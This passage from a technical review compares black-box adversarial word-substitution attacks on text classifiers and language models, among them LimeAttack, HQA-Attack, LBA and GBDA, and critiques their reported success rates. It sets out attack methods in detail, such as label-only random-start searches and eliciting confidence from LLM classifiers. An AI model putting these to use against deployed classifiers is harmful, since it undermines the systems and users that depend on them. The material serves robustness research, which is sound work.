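VIWHard beats LimeAttack on the two datasets with the longest texts and loses on the other three. This fits how they rank words, because LimeAttack's sampling needs more queries as texts get longer. Querying one masked copy per word would take more than 100 queries on an average Yelp or Yahoo text, so LimeAttack's successes on those datasets must come from shorter texts, a smaller sample than the published method describes, or uncounted queries.

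The success rates reported in *PivotAttack* are probably too high, because they may include texts that the victim already got wrong. Every rate, for every attack and victim, is above the victim's original error rate on that dataset, as it would be if those texts counted as successes. The success formula in *LimeAttack* does count them, since it divides by the whole dataset and counts every wrong label. If *PivotAttack* does the same, the after-attack accuracy $A_1$ is 100% minus the reported rate, and the usual formula $(A_0 - A_1)/A_0$, where $A_0$ is the original accuracy, corrects for the original errors. For PivotAttack against BERT, the corrected success rate would be about 6% on Yelp, 24% on Yahoo, 38% on MR, 10% on Amazon and 30% on SST-2.

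Zhu and colleagues also tested convolutional networks and LSTMs with 100 queries. On MR, LimeAttack reached 49.9% and 47.6% against these older networks, but 29.2% against BERT. *PivotAttack* reports 40.1% for the corresponding BERT test, although the two BERT classifiers were almost equally accurate. Against BERT, LimeAttack led older label-only attacks by 0.9 to 2.2 points on four datasets, and some of these leads could be due to chance. Its altered texts had a similarity of about 0.95 on MR and SST-2 and 0.97 on AG News and Yahoo, while three of the four older attacks scored at least 0.97 on all four datasets.

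On Yelp, PivotAttack's texts had a similarity of 0.995 and LimeAttack's 0.993. PivotAttack changes only one or two words in a 133-word review, so high similarity is unsurprising. The comparison doesn't include VIWHard.

Limiting the share of changed words also affects the short-text results. Zhu and colleagues accept an altered text only if less than 10% of its words have changed, which allows one replacement in an average MR review. PivotAttack relaxes its limit while it has queries left. With the limit fixed at 10%, its success rate against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp. These rates are slightly below those of LimeAttack on MR (48.3%) and TextHacker, an older attack, on Yelp (14.5%). If the other attacks had a 10% limit, PivotAttack led in these two tests because it was allowed to change more words.

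### What the missing scores cost

In the appendices to an earlier version, *LimeAttack* (2023), Zhu and colleagues removed the query budget and kept the same 10% limit on changes for every attack. Without the budget, the results show more clearly how much scores help an attacker.

| Attack on MR | What it sees | Success against BERT | Queries | Success against a convolutional network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
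| BERT-Attack | Scores | 35.0% | 29 | 46.3% | 28 |
| TextFooler | Scores | 46.5% | 51 | 60.9% | 52 |
| LimeAttack | Labels | 47.6% | 821 | 62.5% | 269 |

The comparison with TextFooler is more useful, because both it and LimeAttack choose among 50 neighbours in the same kind of word-vector table. LimeAttack matched TextFooler's success but used about five times as many queries against the convolutional network and 16 times as many against BERT. The result for BERT-Attack probably understates how well that attack can perform. Ranking 18 words takes 19 queries, leaving only about ten for testing candidates, which is consistent with TextAttack's reduced default of eight candidates per word.

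LimeAttack's success here doesn't prove that its ranking is good, because 821 queries were enough to try every permitted single replacement in any order. About half the words in a review are stop words, and testing 50 replacements for each of the other nine would take only 450 queries.

### Large language models as victims

Someone who uses a large language model as a classifier can ask it to answer just "positive" or "negative". Zhu and colleagues attacked several such models on 100 MR reviews with 100 queries each. They reported that LimeAttack had a success rate of 61% against GPT-3 and 25% against the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. In both cases, it changed about 5% to 6% of the words, and the similarity was 0.95. With only 100 reviews, the ChatGPT success rate could easily be off by eight points either way.

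They also observe that more accurate models resist the attack better. If original errors count as successes, this is partly because more accurate models start with fewer errors. GPT-3 doesn't fit the pattern. It was more accurate than DeBERTa (82% versus 79%), but the attack succeeded on it more often (61% versus 52%).

*PivotAttack* covers newer but much smaller models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 billion. "Zero-shot" means the model had only an instruction and no training for the task. The estimates in the table were calculated by applying the correction above to PivotAttack's results with 100 queries.

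| Victim | Dataset | Accuracy before | Reported success | Estimated success on correct texts | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Yelp | 89.0% | 16.1% | 6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Yahoo | 23.7% | 93.5% | 73% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | MR | 79.7% | 44.1% | 30% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | Yelp | 81.7% | 39.8% | 26% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | Yahoo | 19.6% | 88.7% | 42% | 1.0% |
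| Gemma 3, zero-shot | MR | 71.5% | 62.2% | 47% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Yelp | 98.3% | 3.9% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | Yahoo | 64.0% | 46.2% | 16% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | MR | 97.0% | 32.1% | 30% | 6.4% |

The most striking figure, 93.5% on Yahoo, comes from a model that misclassified more than three-quarters of the questions before any attack. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, counted only texts that the model initially classified correctly and required a similarity of at least 0.9. Under those conditions, LimeAttack's success rate on this model and dataset was 49.4% with 1,000 queries, whereas *PivotAttack* reports 92.7% with 100.

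On MR, fine-tuning may have corrected Qwen2.5's ordinary mistakes without making it harder to fool. Reported attack success falls from 44.1% to 32.1% after fine-tuning, but the estimated success rate on texts the model classifies correctly is 30% in both cases.

VIWHard and LimeAttack were usually a few points behind PivotAttack. Against the fine-tuned model on MR, for example, they reported 26.4% and 30.0%.

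If the classifier is a language model, the attacker may also be able to ask it for the missing scores. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack that prompts the model to state its confidence in words or as a number between 0 and 1. The attacker can then delete one word at a time and rank the words by how much the stated confidence changes, much as BERT-Attack does with logits. The attacker must control the instructions as well as the text, so someone posting to a platform that uses a fixed prompt would normally see no stated confidence.

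### Does the estimated importance match the victim's?

All three attacks assume that the words they pick are the ones that affect the victim model's prediction. Replacing the estimated ranking with random choices tests this assumption indirectly.

| Attack | Victim and dataset | Query budget | Success with random words | Success with estimated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | BERT, MR | 1,000 | 30.1% | 39.3% |
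| LimeAttack | BERT, SST-2 | 1,000 | 32.1% | 36.5% |
| PivotAttack | LSTM, MR | 100 | 46.0% | 50.6% |
| PivotAttack | LSTM, Yelp | 100 | 13.7% | 16.8% |

The estimates contain some information, since they raise success in every case. The relative gain is larger if the original errors are excluded. For LimeAttack on MR, success would then rise from about 19% to 29%. Still, random choices account for most of the reported success, as they did when BERT-Attack attacked words in random order.

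LIME's estimates also seem slightly worse than those from ordinary deletion when scores are available. *LimeAttack* tests both rankings in the same score-access attack on MR. Against BERT, deletion changed 16.3% of words and LIME changed 17.4%, with nearly equal results of 8.2% and 8.1%. The paper labels these results as success rates, but they are almost certainly the accuracy left after the attack. The extra changes suggest that LIME sometimes ranked a less useful word first.

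A more sophisticated explanation method doesn't help much when labels are scarce. With 100 queries, LIME, SHAP (which estimates each word's average contribution across many combinations) and a decision tree produced success rates within half a point of one another. With 2,000 queries, SHAP and the decision tree were about two points ahead of LIME. The number of labels seems to limit the ranking more than the choice of explanation method does.

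Researchers own the victim models and can see their scores, so they could test the assumption directly by ranking the words by the actual drop in score and measuring how often the estimated ranking agrees with that one. Neither *LimeAttack* nor *PivotAttack* reports this comparison.

*PivotAttack* instead reports a survey of ten computer science students, who found its chosen words slightly more predictable and generally more reasonable than LimeAttack's. For example, in a sentence containing "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", PivotAttack chose "hard" and "resist", while LimeAttack chose "it" from the opening and "even" from later in the sentence. LimeAttack should have filtered out "it" as a stop word, so the version in the survey may have differed from the published method.

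The survey measures agreement with people, and a classifier may well depend on words that people consider trivial. The test was also easy. Students picked two words out of five, and their answer counted as correct if at least one was among the attack's top two, which would happen 70% of the time with random guessing.

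## Label-only access: starting from a misclassified text

Small edits to a correctly classified text rarely change its label, so an attacker who sees only labels learns little from them. Many label-only attacks therefore start from a misclassified text. The attacker replaces many words at random until the label changes, then restores original words or finds better replacements while checking that the label stays wrong.

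If $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the altered one and $f$ the victim, the attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{x'} \ \text{Sim}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

The attacker can compute the similarity locally and needs to query the classifier only to check whether the text is still misclassified. The predicted label is enough for that check.

### Why a wrong label is a useful starting point

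In the earlier example, "The acting was superb and the story moved quickly", each of the five words that aren't stop words had three candidate replacements. The label changed only when both "decent" replaced "superb" and "rapidly" replaced "quickly". An attacker who tried pairs of replacements at random needed about 45 queries to find that pair.

Replacing all five words at once is quicker. One random draw in nine contains both "decent" and "rapidly", so if the other three replacements have no effect, the attacker needs about nine queries to reach a misclassified text such as "The performance was decent and the plot went rapidly".

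Restoring each original word in turn takes five more queries. The label stays negative with "acting", "story" or "moved", but returns to positive with "superb" or "quickly". Because the labels split three to two, each query yields nearly one bit of information, far more than a small edit to the original text usually does.

The attacker finds the same two replacements as BERT-Attack in about 14 queries, compared with BERT-Attack's 16. This advantage disappears with longer candidate lists. With 36 candidates per word and only one working pair, the random start would take about 1,300 queries, while BERT-Attack would need at most 82. The random start works in practice because replacing many words usually damages a text so much that many combinations change the label.

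### The genetic attack

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) brought this strategy to text. Its attack replaces up to 30% of the words with synonyms chosen at random from each word's 50 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. It then puts original words back, starting with the one that brings the text closest to the original, and stops when restoring the next word would make the classifier label the text correctly.

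A genetic algorithm improves the replacements that remain. It keeps a population of about 30 misclassified texts and makes new ones by mixing two of them word by word. In each new text, it picks a changed word and restores the original. If that corrects the label, it tries every synonym instead. It keeps whichever misclassified version is most similar to the original text. The older genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) also combines texts, but it selects them by the victim model's scores.

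On IMDB, the label-only attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.1% and changed 3.1% of the words. TextFooler, which uses scores, reduced accuracy to 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words. On AG News, the label-only attack reduced accuracy to 5.8% and changed 12.2% of the words, while TextFooler reduced accuracy to 12.5% and changed 22.0% of the words.

The label-only attacker does better than TextFooler, despite having less information, because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes and never removes unnecessary replacements. An attacker with scores could also remove them, so the comparison doesn't show that labels are as useful as scores.

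The clean-up and the genetic algorithm both restore original words, so their effects overlap. On IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. The clean-up alone cut this to 6.0%, the genetic algorithm alone to 4.2%, and the two together to 3.1%. Cleaning up first also made the genetic algorithm at least five times faster on average, but one generation can still take about 1,500 queries, because the algorithm tests up to 50 synonyms in each of 29 new texts. It may run for 100 generations.

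### TextHacker: learning importance from restored words

The restorations in the worked example also showed which words mattered. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) records this information and uses it to guide the search. It gives every candidate at every position, including the original word, a weight that starts at zero.

The attacker picks up to five changed words and replaces each with either its original or another synonym. With a reward of $r = 0.5$, the weights then change as follows:

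| Result of the edit | New word | Word it replaced | Whole position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text still misclassified | $+r$ | $-2r$ | $-r$ |
| Label correct again | $-r$ | $+2r$ | $+r$ |

A position's weight is the sum of its candidates' weights. If putting "superb" back corrects the label, "decent" gains 1 and "superb" loses 0.5, so the position gains 0.5. The attacker is then less likely to change that position again. If putting "acting" back leaves the label wrong, its position loses 0.5. But when several words change at once, they all receive the same reward, so an irrelevant word can be rewarded for the effect of an important one.

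With 2,000 queries per text and four synonyms per word, TextHacker succeeded against BERT on 81.5% of IMDB reviews, compared with 77.0% for the 2020 genetic attack. An attack counted as successful only if it changed less than 25% of the words. TextHacker's learned word-importance weights mainly reduce the number of changes. Without them, it still succeeded on 79.6% of reviews but changed 6.2% of the words instead of 3.4%.

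Yu and colleagues also compared the learned weights with the actual changes in BERT's confidence, a check that *LimeAttack* and *PivotAttack* lack. In the film review they analysed most closely, the most important words were the same by both measures. This is encouraging, but a few illustrated examples can't establish how often the weights are right.

TextHacker also beat the older genetic attack, which uses the classifier's scores but succeeded only 50.9% of the time on IMDB. This result depends heavily on the older attack's settings. With a population of four texts, the same size TextHacker uses, the older attack succeeded 88.2% of the time, although it changed 9.4% of the words.

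### Searching by direction

Testing every synonym takes many queries, so several attacks try to estimate which kind of replacement would work better. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) represents the changes to a text as a matrix of vectors, each giving the shift from an original word to its replacement. It improves a single matrix instead of maintaining a population of texts. The objective rewards overall similarity between the original and altered texts, keeps each replacement close to the original word, and penalises the number of changed words.

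TextHoaxer estimates a gradient by sampling because the attacker can't compute one from the victim's weights. LeapAttack, a related method from 2022, moves the text close to the point where the label changes, estimates a direction there from random samples, and looks for words that lie in that direction. With both methods, as with white-box attacks on text, the best direction may lead to a point with no suitable word.

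*SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that inaccurate gradient estimates waste queries. Its simpler method tests a few random synonyms to find one that keeps the text misclassified, then tries other synonyms near it, starting with those closest to the original word.

The same team's next attack returned to directions but estimated them without queries. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *HQA-Attack*, first restore original words, recalculating the best order after each restoration. For each word that is still changed, they test five random synonyms and keep the best that leaves the label wrong, called the transition word. They then take five synonyms of the transition word and compute

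$$u = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \alpha_j\,(v_j - \bar{v}), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{s_j - \bar{s}}{\sum_l |s_l - \bar{s}|}$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the vector of the transition word, and $\bar{s}$ is the similarity between the original text and the version containing that word. $v_j$ and $s_j$ are the same quantities for synonym $j$. A synonym that makes the text more similar to the original moves $u$ towards that synonym's vector, and one that makes it less similar moves $u$ away. The attacker then looks for a word in the direction of $u$ that keeps the text misclassified. The attacker queries the victim model only for this last check and to choose the transition word.

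The table gives the similarity and the share of changed words for attacks on BERT. The SSPAttack figures come from the earlier paper, and the others come from a comparison with 1,000 queries per text.

| Dataset | Genetic attack | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | SSPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.625, 14.5% | 0.673, 11.9% | 0.616, 14.6% | 0.742, 11.1% | 0.735, 10.6% |
| AG News | 0.605, 17.8% | 0.632, 15.8% | 0.626, 16.1% | 0.738, 11.0% | 0.734, 10.1% |
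| Yelp | 0.719, 10.4% | 0.738, 9.6% | 0.727, 9.9% | 0.819, 6.8% | 0.837, 5.3% |
| IMDB | 0.832, 5.6% | 0.847, 5.2% | 0.840, 5.0% | 0.892, 3.6% | 0.909, 2.5% |

HQA-Attack clearly improves on the three attacks it is compared with. But the comparison leaves out SSPAttack, whose published results are about as good on short texts and better on long ones. The HQA-Attack and SSPAttack papers report nearly the same results for TextHoaxer, which suggests that their test conditions were similar.

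### One random start, one success rate

All four attacks in the HQA-Attack comparison left BERT with the same accuracy on each dataset, between 0.1% and 2.9% depending on the dataset. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacks all used the same random start, which determines this accuracy. The later steps improve the text but can't turn a failed start into a success.

The high success rates mean only that replacing enough words with supposed synonyms changes the label. Against a convolutional network, the random start changed 31% to 43% of the words on average, and the resulting texts had a similarity of only 0.18 to 0.35 to the originals. The rest of the attack has to turn such a text into one that a reader might accept, and its success rate depends on the quality standard used.

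### LBA: sampling with few queries

The earlier attacks usually improve one text step by step, and a position they have restored tends to stay restored. *LBA* instead uses a version of Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The attack proposes a random change and accepts it with a probability that depends on how good the new text looks.

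After the usual random start and restoration, LBA repeats these steps:

1. It picks one of the changed positions at random and a random synonym for it, giving a proposed text $x'$.
2. It compares $x'$ with the current text $x^*$ and calculates an acceptance rate.
3. It compares that rate with a random number. If it rejects the proposal, it makes another without using a query.
4. If it accepts the proposal, it queries the victim. When the label is wrong, it tries to restore more original words and updates the best text found so far.

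The acceptance rate is

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\,g(x' \mid x^*)}\right), \qquad \pi(x') = A(x')\,Q(x')$$

The target function $\pi$ multiplies "aggressiveness", $A$, by quality, $Q$. Aggressiveness depends on which position $j$ the proposal changes:

$$A(x') = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}$$

The count $f(j)$ is the number of times position $j$ was changed in texts that fooled the victim. LBA calls this the label-flip frequency and uses it in place of the importance score that BERT-Attack computes from the victim's scores. A position can therefore gain importance just by being changed more often. The exponential also magnifies small differences in count. A lead of two multiplies the ratio by 7.4 and a lead of five by 148, so the counts may soon outweigh quality unless the program rescales them.

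The quality score is a weighted sum: 0.50 for reducing the number of changed words, 0.25 for semantic similarity, 0.15 for avoiding new grammatical errors and 0.10 for a term based on perplexity. As printed, the perplexity term grows as the text becomes less fluent, so clumsy wording raises the score unless the program reverses the term.

The factor $g$ is also odd. It should correct for a proposal rule that favours some texts over others, but LBA has no such bias because it picks positions and synonyms at random. The printed formula nevertheless makes $g$ depend on similarity. If a proposal raises similarity from 0.80 to 0.85, $g$ lowers the ratio by about 5%, while the similarity term in a quality score of 0.6 raises it by only 2%. The usual guarantees for Metropolis-Hastings therefore don't apply to the method as printed, and LBA is better understood as a heuristic that filters proposals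 before querying the classifier.

The filter helps. On MR, when LBA used the counts as well as quality, the share of accepted proposals that fooled BERT rose from 21.8% to 28.8%, and the share of changed words fell from 16.6% to 14.0%.

### LBA's results on six victims

The experiments used three query budgets for each dataset, based on the average number of queries that TextFooler needs. The smallest was 50 queries for MR, 100 for AG News, 200 for Yelp and 400 for IMDB. The budgets include the queries used for the random start. The table shows the share of words changed by LBA and by the best of the other label-only attacks at the smallest budget.

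| Victim | Success on MR | Words changed: LBA, best other | Success on Yelp | Words changed: LBA, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 95.1% | 13.3%, 19.3% | 96.8% | 6.8%, 15.4% |
| LSTM | 94.4% | 12.0%, 19.8% | 97.8% | 5.8%, 14.9% |
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0%, 21.6% | 97.1% | 8.2%, 17.2% |
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) | 89.6% | 14.9%, 21.0% | 63.1% | 12.9%, 27.9% |
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 96.6% | 11.4%, 14.8% | 74.7% | 9.8%, 23.0% |
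| "GPT-4o" | 71.7% | 19.8%, 31.8% | 50.7% | 22.3%, 31.4% |

The success rates again come from the random starting point that the methods share. LBA's contribution is changing far fewer words with the same number of queries. On short texts, its lead shrinks as the query budget grows. With 150 queries on MR, LBA changed 12.1% of the words and HQA-Attack changed 14.4%, with almost identical similarity.

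The last victim was the hardest to fool, but it isn't clear which model it was, because the set-up lists it as GPT-4o-mini-tts, a text-to-speech model. Even LBA had to change about a fifth of the words in a text to fool it, so many of the altered texts would look strange to a reader.

LBA's large lead over HQA-Attack on long texts may partly reflect how HQA-Attack ran in the newer experiment. In that experiment, with 1,000 queries on IMDB, LBA changed 3.7% of the words in attacks on BERT, while HQA-Attack changed 10.1%. HQA-Attack's own paper reports changing only 3.6% with the same budget, though the two teams used different BERT classifiers.

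To check whether the attacks preserved meaning, the researchers asked GPT-4o to label the texts that had fooled BERT with the smallest budget. On Yelp, it correctly labeled 94.7% of LBA's texts, compared with 98.4% of the originals. On MR, it correctly labeled only 66.2% of LBA's texts, compared with 91.5% of the originals. About a quarter of the apparent successes on MR's short reviews may therefore have changed the opinion, or at least made it unclear.

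### OASIS: seven attacks under the same limits

The HQA-Attack and LBA experiments compare label-only attacks by quality, because attacks with the same random start share a success rate. *OASIS*, by Chen and colleagues, instead sets a quality standard and counts how many attacks meet it. As in the LimeAttack test described earlier, every attack was allowed 1,000 queries and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.9. It could also change at most 10% of the words.

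These limits greatly affect success rates. On AG News, the published accuracies for HQA-Attack imply success rates of about 98% against a convolutional network and 94% against an LSTM. In *OASIS*, with the same query budget, HQA-Attack succeeded 58.9% of the time against a convolutional network and 42.2% against an LSTM.

The averages below, calculated from the published success rates, cover SST-2, AG News, Yahoo and Yelp.

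| Attack | Convolutional network | LSTM | DistilBERT | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack | 63% | 53% | 51% | 18% | 49% |
| TextHoaxer | 57% | 51% | 43% | 12% | 35% |
| LeapAttack | 52% | 47% | 31% | 33% | 45% |
| SSPAttack | 52% | 48% | 41% | 13% | 25% |
| TextHacker | 50% | 45% | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| LimeAttack | 34% | 30% | 24% | 47% | 19% |
| VIWHard | 26% | 27% | 20% | 41% | 16% |
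| Chain of three attacks | 69% | 59% | 54% | 50% | 51% |

HQA-Attack was the best single attack on every victim model except the zero-shot one. It also beat SSPAttack in all 20 tests, so it is the stronger of the two, at least under these limits. Their separate papers had left that question open.

VIWHard, which estimates word importance on a local model, came last against three of the five victim models. Against zero-shot Qwen2.5, it came second to LimeAttack, which also estimates word importance before replacing words. VIWHard's successful attacks on Qwen2.5 changed only 1.4% to 6.7% of the words, depending on the dataset. It is unclear why a model that changes its answer after so few replacements would resist attacks that begin by replacing many words.

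The chain in the last row runs HQA-Attack, then VIWHard if that fails, then TextHacker, all within the same 1,000 queries. Chen and colleagues chose this order to balance success against the number of changed words, using 100 MR reviews and a BERT classifier, then kept it for every other victim and dataset. There are only 210 ordered chains of three, fewer than the number of evaluations their search allowed, although they consider testing all possible chains impractical.

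The best attacks tended to succeed on the same texts, so adding a weaker but different attack helped more than adding another strong one. Against fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on SST-2, the chosen chain succeeded 42.0% of the time, compared with 40.1% for the three strongest attacks and 34.5% for a random chain.

A chain that begins with HQA-Attack should succeed at least as often as HQA-Attack alone, because the other attacks run only when it fails. But against the fine-tuned model on Yahoo, HQA-Attack alone succeeded 55.8% of the time, while the chain of HQA-Attack, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack succeeded only 49.5% of the time. The settings must have differed, or the results vary by several points between runs. In 16 of the 20 tests, the chosen chain led the best single attack by less than this 6.3-point gap. The evidence that different attacks succeed on different texts is therefore stronger than the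 evidence for this particular chain.

### Why these attacks use synonym lists

VIWHard is the only one of the seven that takes its replacements from a masked language model. The others use word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and move antonyms apart.

Antonyms are especially harmful after a random start. If "terrible" is on the list for "superb", a random draw may include it and change the label at once. The clean-up then undoes the harmless replacements but keeps "terrible", because restoring "superb" would change the label back.

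A fixed list also makes the search easier. TextHacker needs the same candidates at each position throughout an attack, because its weights would otherwise lose their meaning. A masked language model's predictions depend on the surrounding words, and a random start replaces many of those words. An attack can avoid this problem by generating all its lists from the original text before changing anything, as BERT-Attack does.

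Liu and colleagues tested the alternative directly. In an appendix to *HQA-Attack* (2024), they replaced the synonym lists with candidates from BERT and attacked a convolutional network:

| Dataset | Synonym list: similarity, words changed | BERT candidates: similarity, words changed |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.827, 8.8% | 0.813, 10.8% |
| Yelp | 0.878, 6.3% | 0.879, 6.2% |
| IMDB | 0.931, 3.3% | 0.922, 3.7% |

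BERT's candidates were slightly worse on two datasets and about equal on the third, so they work with a label-only search but don't improve it by these measures. The measures barely reflect whether a word reads naturally in its sentence, where BERT's candidates should have an advantage.

Synonym lists can produce very poor substitutions. One of LBA's showcase examples, an attack on LLaMA 2, changes a restaurant's "top notch" service to "top buttocks". Maheshwary and colleagues show a less absurd case in which "skating resorts" replaces "ski resorts". The victim model was classifying whether a statement about reaching larger ski resorts followed from another sentence, so its changed answer was arguably correct.

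Synonym lists can't cover every name or new expression. *HQA-Attack* also notes that its method can't change the length of a text. A label-only attack that could also insert and merge words, as CLARE does, would have a larger search space but might find better adversarial texts.

### How this compares with BERT-Attack

None of these experiments tests BERT-Attack alone with only labels. *OASIS* combines a modified version, BAm2, with a genetic attack that takes over when BAm2 fails. The combination averaged 31% against DistilBERT, well below HQA-Attack's 51%. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they adapted BAm2 to work without scores.

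The published results allow a rough comparison between BERT-Attack using scores and LBA using labels. Both attacked fine-tuned BERT classifiers, but not the same ones.

| Dataset | Attack | Queries per text | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT-Attack, scores | 454 on average | 87.5% | 4.4% |
| IMDB | LBA, labels | At most 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| AG News | BERT-Attack, scores | 213 on average | 88.7% | 15.4% |
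| AG News | LBA, labels | At most 200 | 86.0% | 13.7% |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack, scores | 273 on average | 94.7% | 4.1% |
| Yelp | LBA, labels | At most 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% |

By 2026, a label-only attack could roughly match the results BERT-Attack achieved in 2020 using the classifier's scores, although it changed twice as many words on Yelp. Withholding scores is therefore weak protection for a classifier that allows a few hundred queries per text.

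Access to scores is still useful because score-based searches have also improved. With candidates from BERT, the Bayesian search by Lee and colleagues succeeded on 98.9% of IMDB reviews, using an average of 353 queries. LBA succeeded on 93.3% with a limit of 1,000 queries.

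## Substitute models and commercial services

BERT-Attack needs the victim model's scores while it searches. An attacker who can't get them can run the attack on a substitute model and submit only the finished text to the victim. Li and colleagues tested this approach by attacking one classifier and giving the resulting texts to two others. For MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, one of the three classifiers was ESIM, an older network that encodes the two sentences separately.

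| Dataset | Victim | Accuracy before | After a direct attack | After texts made against another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 10.2% | 78% (BERT), 75% (BERT-large) |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 11.4% | 83% (LSTM), 71% (BERT-large) |
| IMDB | BERT-large | 98.2% | 12.4% | 87% (LSTM), 86% (BERT) |
| MNLI | ESIM | 76.2% | 9.6% | 59% (BERT), 60% (BERT-large) |
| MNLI | BERT | 85.1% | 7.9% or 11.9%, depending on the sentence changed | 60% (ESIM), 45% (BERT-large) |
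| MNLI | BERT-large | 86.4% | 13.2% | 59% (ESIM), 43% (BERT) |

On IMDB, direct attacks succeed 87% to 89% of the time, but transferred texts succeed only 9% to 22% of the time. On MNLI, transferred texts succeed 21% to 50% of the time. These transfer rates are derived by assuming that Li and colleagues transferred all their test texts. If they transferred only the texts that had fooled the substitute, the rates would be 13% to 29% on IMDB and 40% to 57% on MNLI.

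Jin and colleagues also found that TextFooler's adversarial texts transferred better between models on sentence pairs than on single texts. Some of the apparent transfer may not reflect model errors, because changing one word in a sentence pair can easily change the correct answer.

Not all other attacks follow this pattern. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes a beam-search attack. On texts from this attack that had all fooled BERT, an LSTM was 52.5% accurate for Yelp reviews and ESIM was 65.1% accurate for MNLI, so the reviews transferred better.

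### Why texts that fool one model often fail on another

Li and colleagues don't explain the poor transfer, but it may stem from when the search ends. BERT-Attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its texts often end up barely across the substitute's boundary between labels.

In the earlier worked example, the attack lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.44. This reduced the log-odds of "positive" from 2.44 to −0.24, a shift of 2.68. Another classifier that started with the same confidence would change its label only if the same replacements shifted its log-odds by at least 91% as much, since $2.44/2.68 \approx 0.91$.

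The search chooses replacements for their effect on the substitute model, so they will usually have less effect on a classifier with different training. When the search picks the most effective of 36 candidates for a position, part of that candidate's advantage probably comes from a quirk of the substitute, and the other classifier won't share all of the substitute's quirks.

In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared how well five attacks transfer, including their own, T-PGD. They altered short film-review sentences from SST-2 by attacking BERT, then tested the altered sentences on RoBERTa. The last column shows what each attack achieved when it could query RoBERTa during the search.

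| Attack | Success on RoBERTa with texts made against BERT | Success when attacking RoBERTa directly |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 11.0% | 93.5% |
| TextFooler | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| PWWS | 28.2% | 77.0% |
| PSO | 44.7% | 85.5% |
| T-PGD | 45.3% | 94.8% |

Of the four older attacks, BERT-Attack was the most successful with direct access to the target model and the least successful without it. RoBERTa mislabels 5.8% of unaltered SST-2 texts, so some of the 11% may be errors it would have made without the attack.

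Stopping early can't fully explain BERT-Attack's lower transfer rate, because PWWS also stops when the label changes, and its texts transferred more than twice as often. BERT-Attack didn't change too few words either. In a separate SST-2 test against another model, XLNet, it changed 24% of the words, more than any of the other four attacks.

The source of the replacement words may also affect how well an attack transfers. PSO, which searches with a population of altered texts, takes its words from a resource that breaks meanings into basic units. According to *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), such replacements often transfer better than others. BERT's candidates are words that a masked language model predicts in that context, and they may be equally predictable to RoBERTa, another masked language model.

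### GBDA: optimising a distribution over words

An attacker who owns the substitute model can compute its gradients, which BERT-Attack never uses. VIWHard uses a local model only to decide which words to attack, but GBDA, Guo and colleagues' gradient-based attack, also uses one to choose the replacement words.

GBDA keeps a probability for every token at each position, which it computes by applying the softmax to a table of numbers, $\Theta$. The original token's entry starts at 12 or 15, and all the others start at 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this gives the original token a starting probability of about 76% or 98%, respectively.

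The attack then adds random noise $g$ and computes

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\bigl((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\bigr)}{\sum_v \exp\bigl((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\bigr)}$$

At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the weight at position $i$ falls on a single token, as in a real text, but the expression still has a gradient. The substitute receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, and the attack adjusts $\Theta$ over 100 steps to minimise

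$$\ell + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \cdot (\text{penalty for unlikely wording}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cdot (\text{penalty for changed meaning})$$

The weights $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalties, and the first term is

$$\ell = \max\Bigl(z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k + \kappa,\ 0\Bigr)$$

where $z_y$ is the substitute's logit for the correct label. This term reaches zero only when a wrong label leads by at least $\kappa$, which Guo and colleagues set to 3, 5 or 10. In the worked example, a lead of 5 would give the wrong label a probability of 99.3%, compared with the 56% at which BERT-Attack stopped. Another classifier would then change its label even if the replacements affected it only a third as strongly, because $2.44/(2.44 + 5) \approx 0.33$.

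Once the table is ready, the attacker can draw as many different texts from it as needed. If each draw has a 5% chance of fooling the victim, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% after 20 draws and 99% after 100. Repeated sampling can therefore turn weak transfer into a high success rate, but each attempt takes a query.

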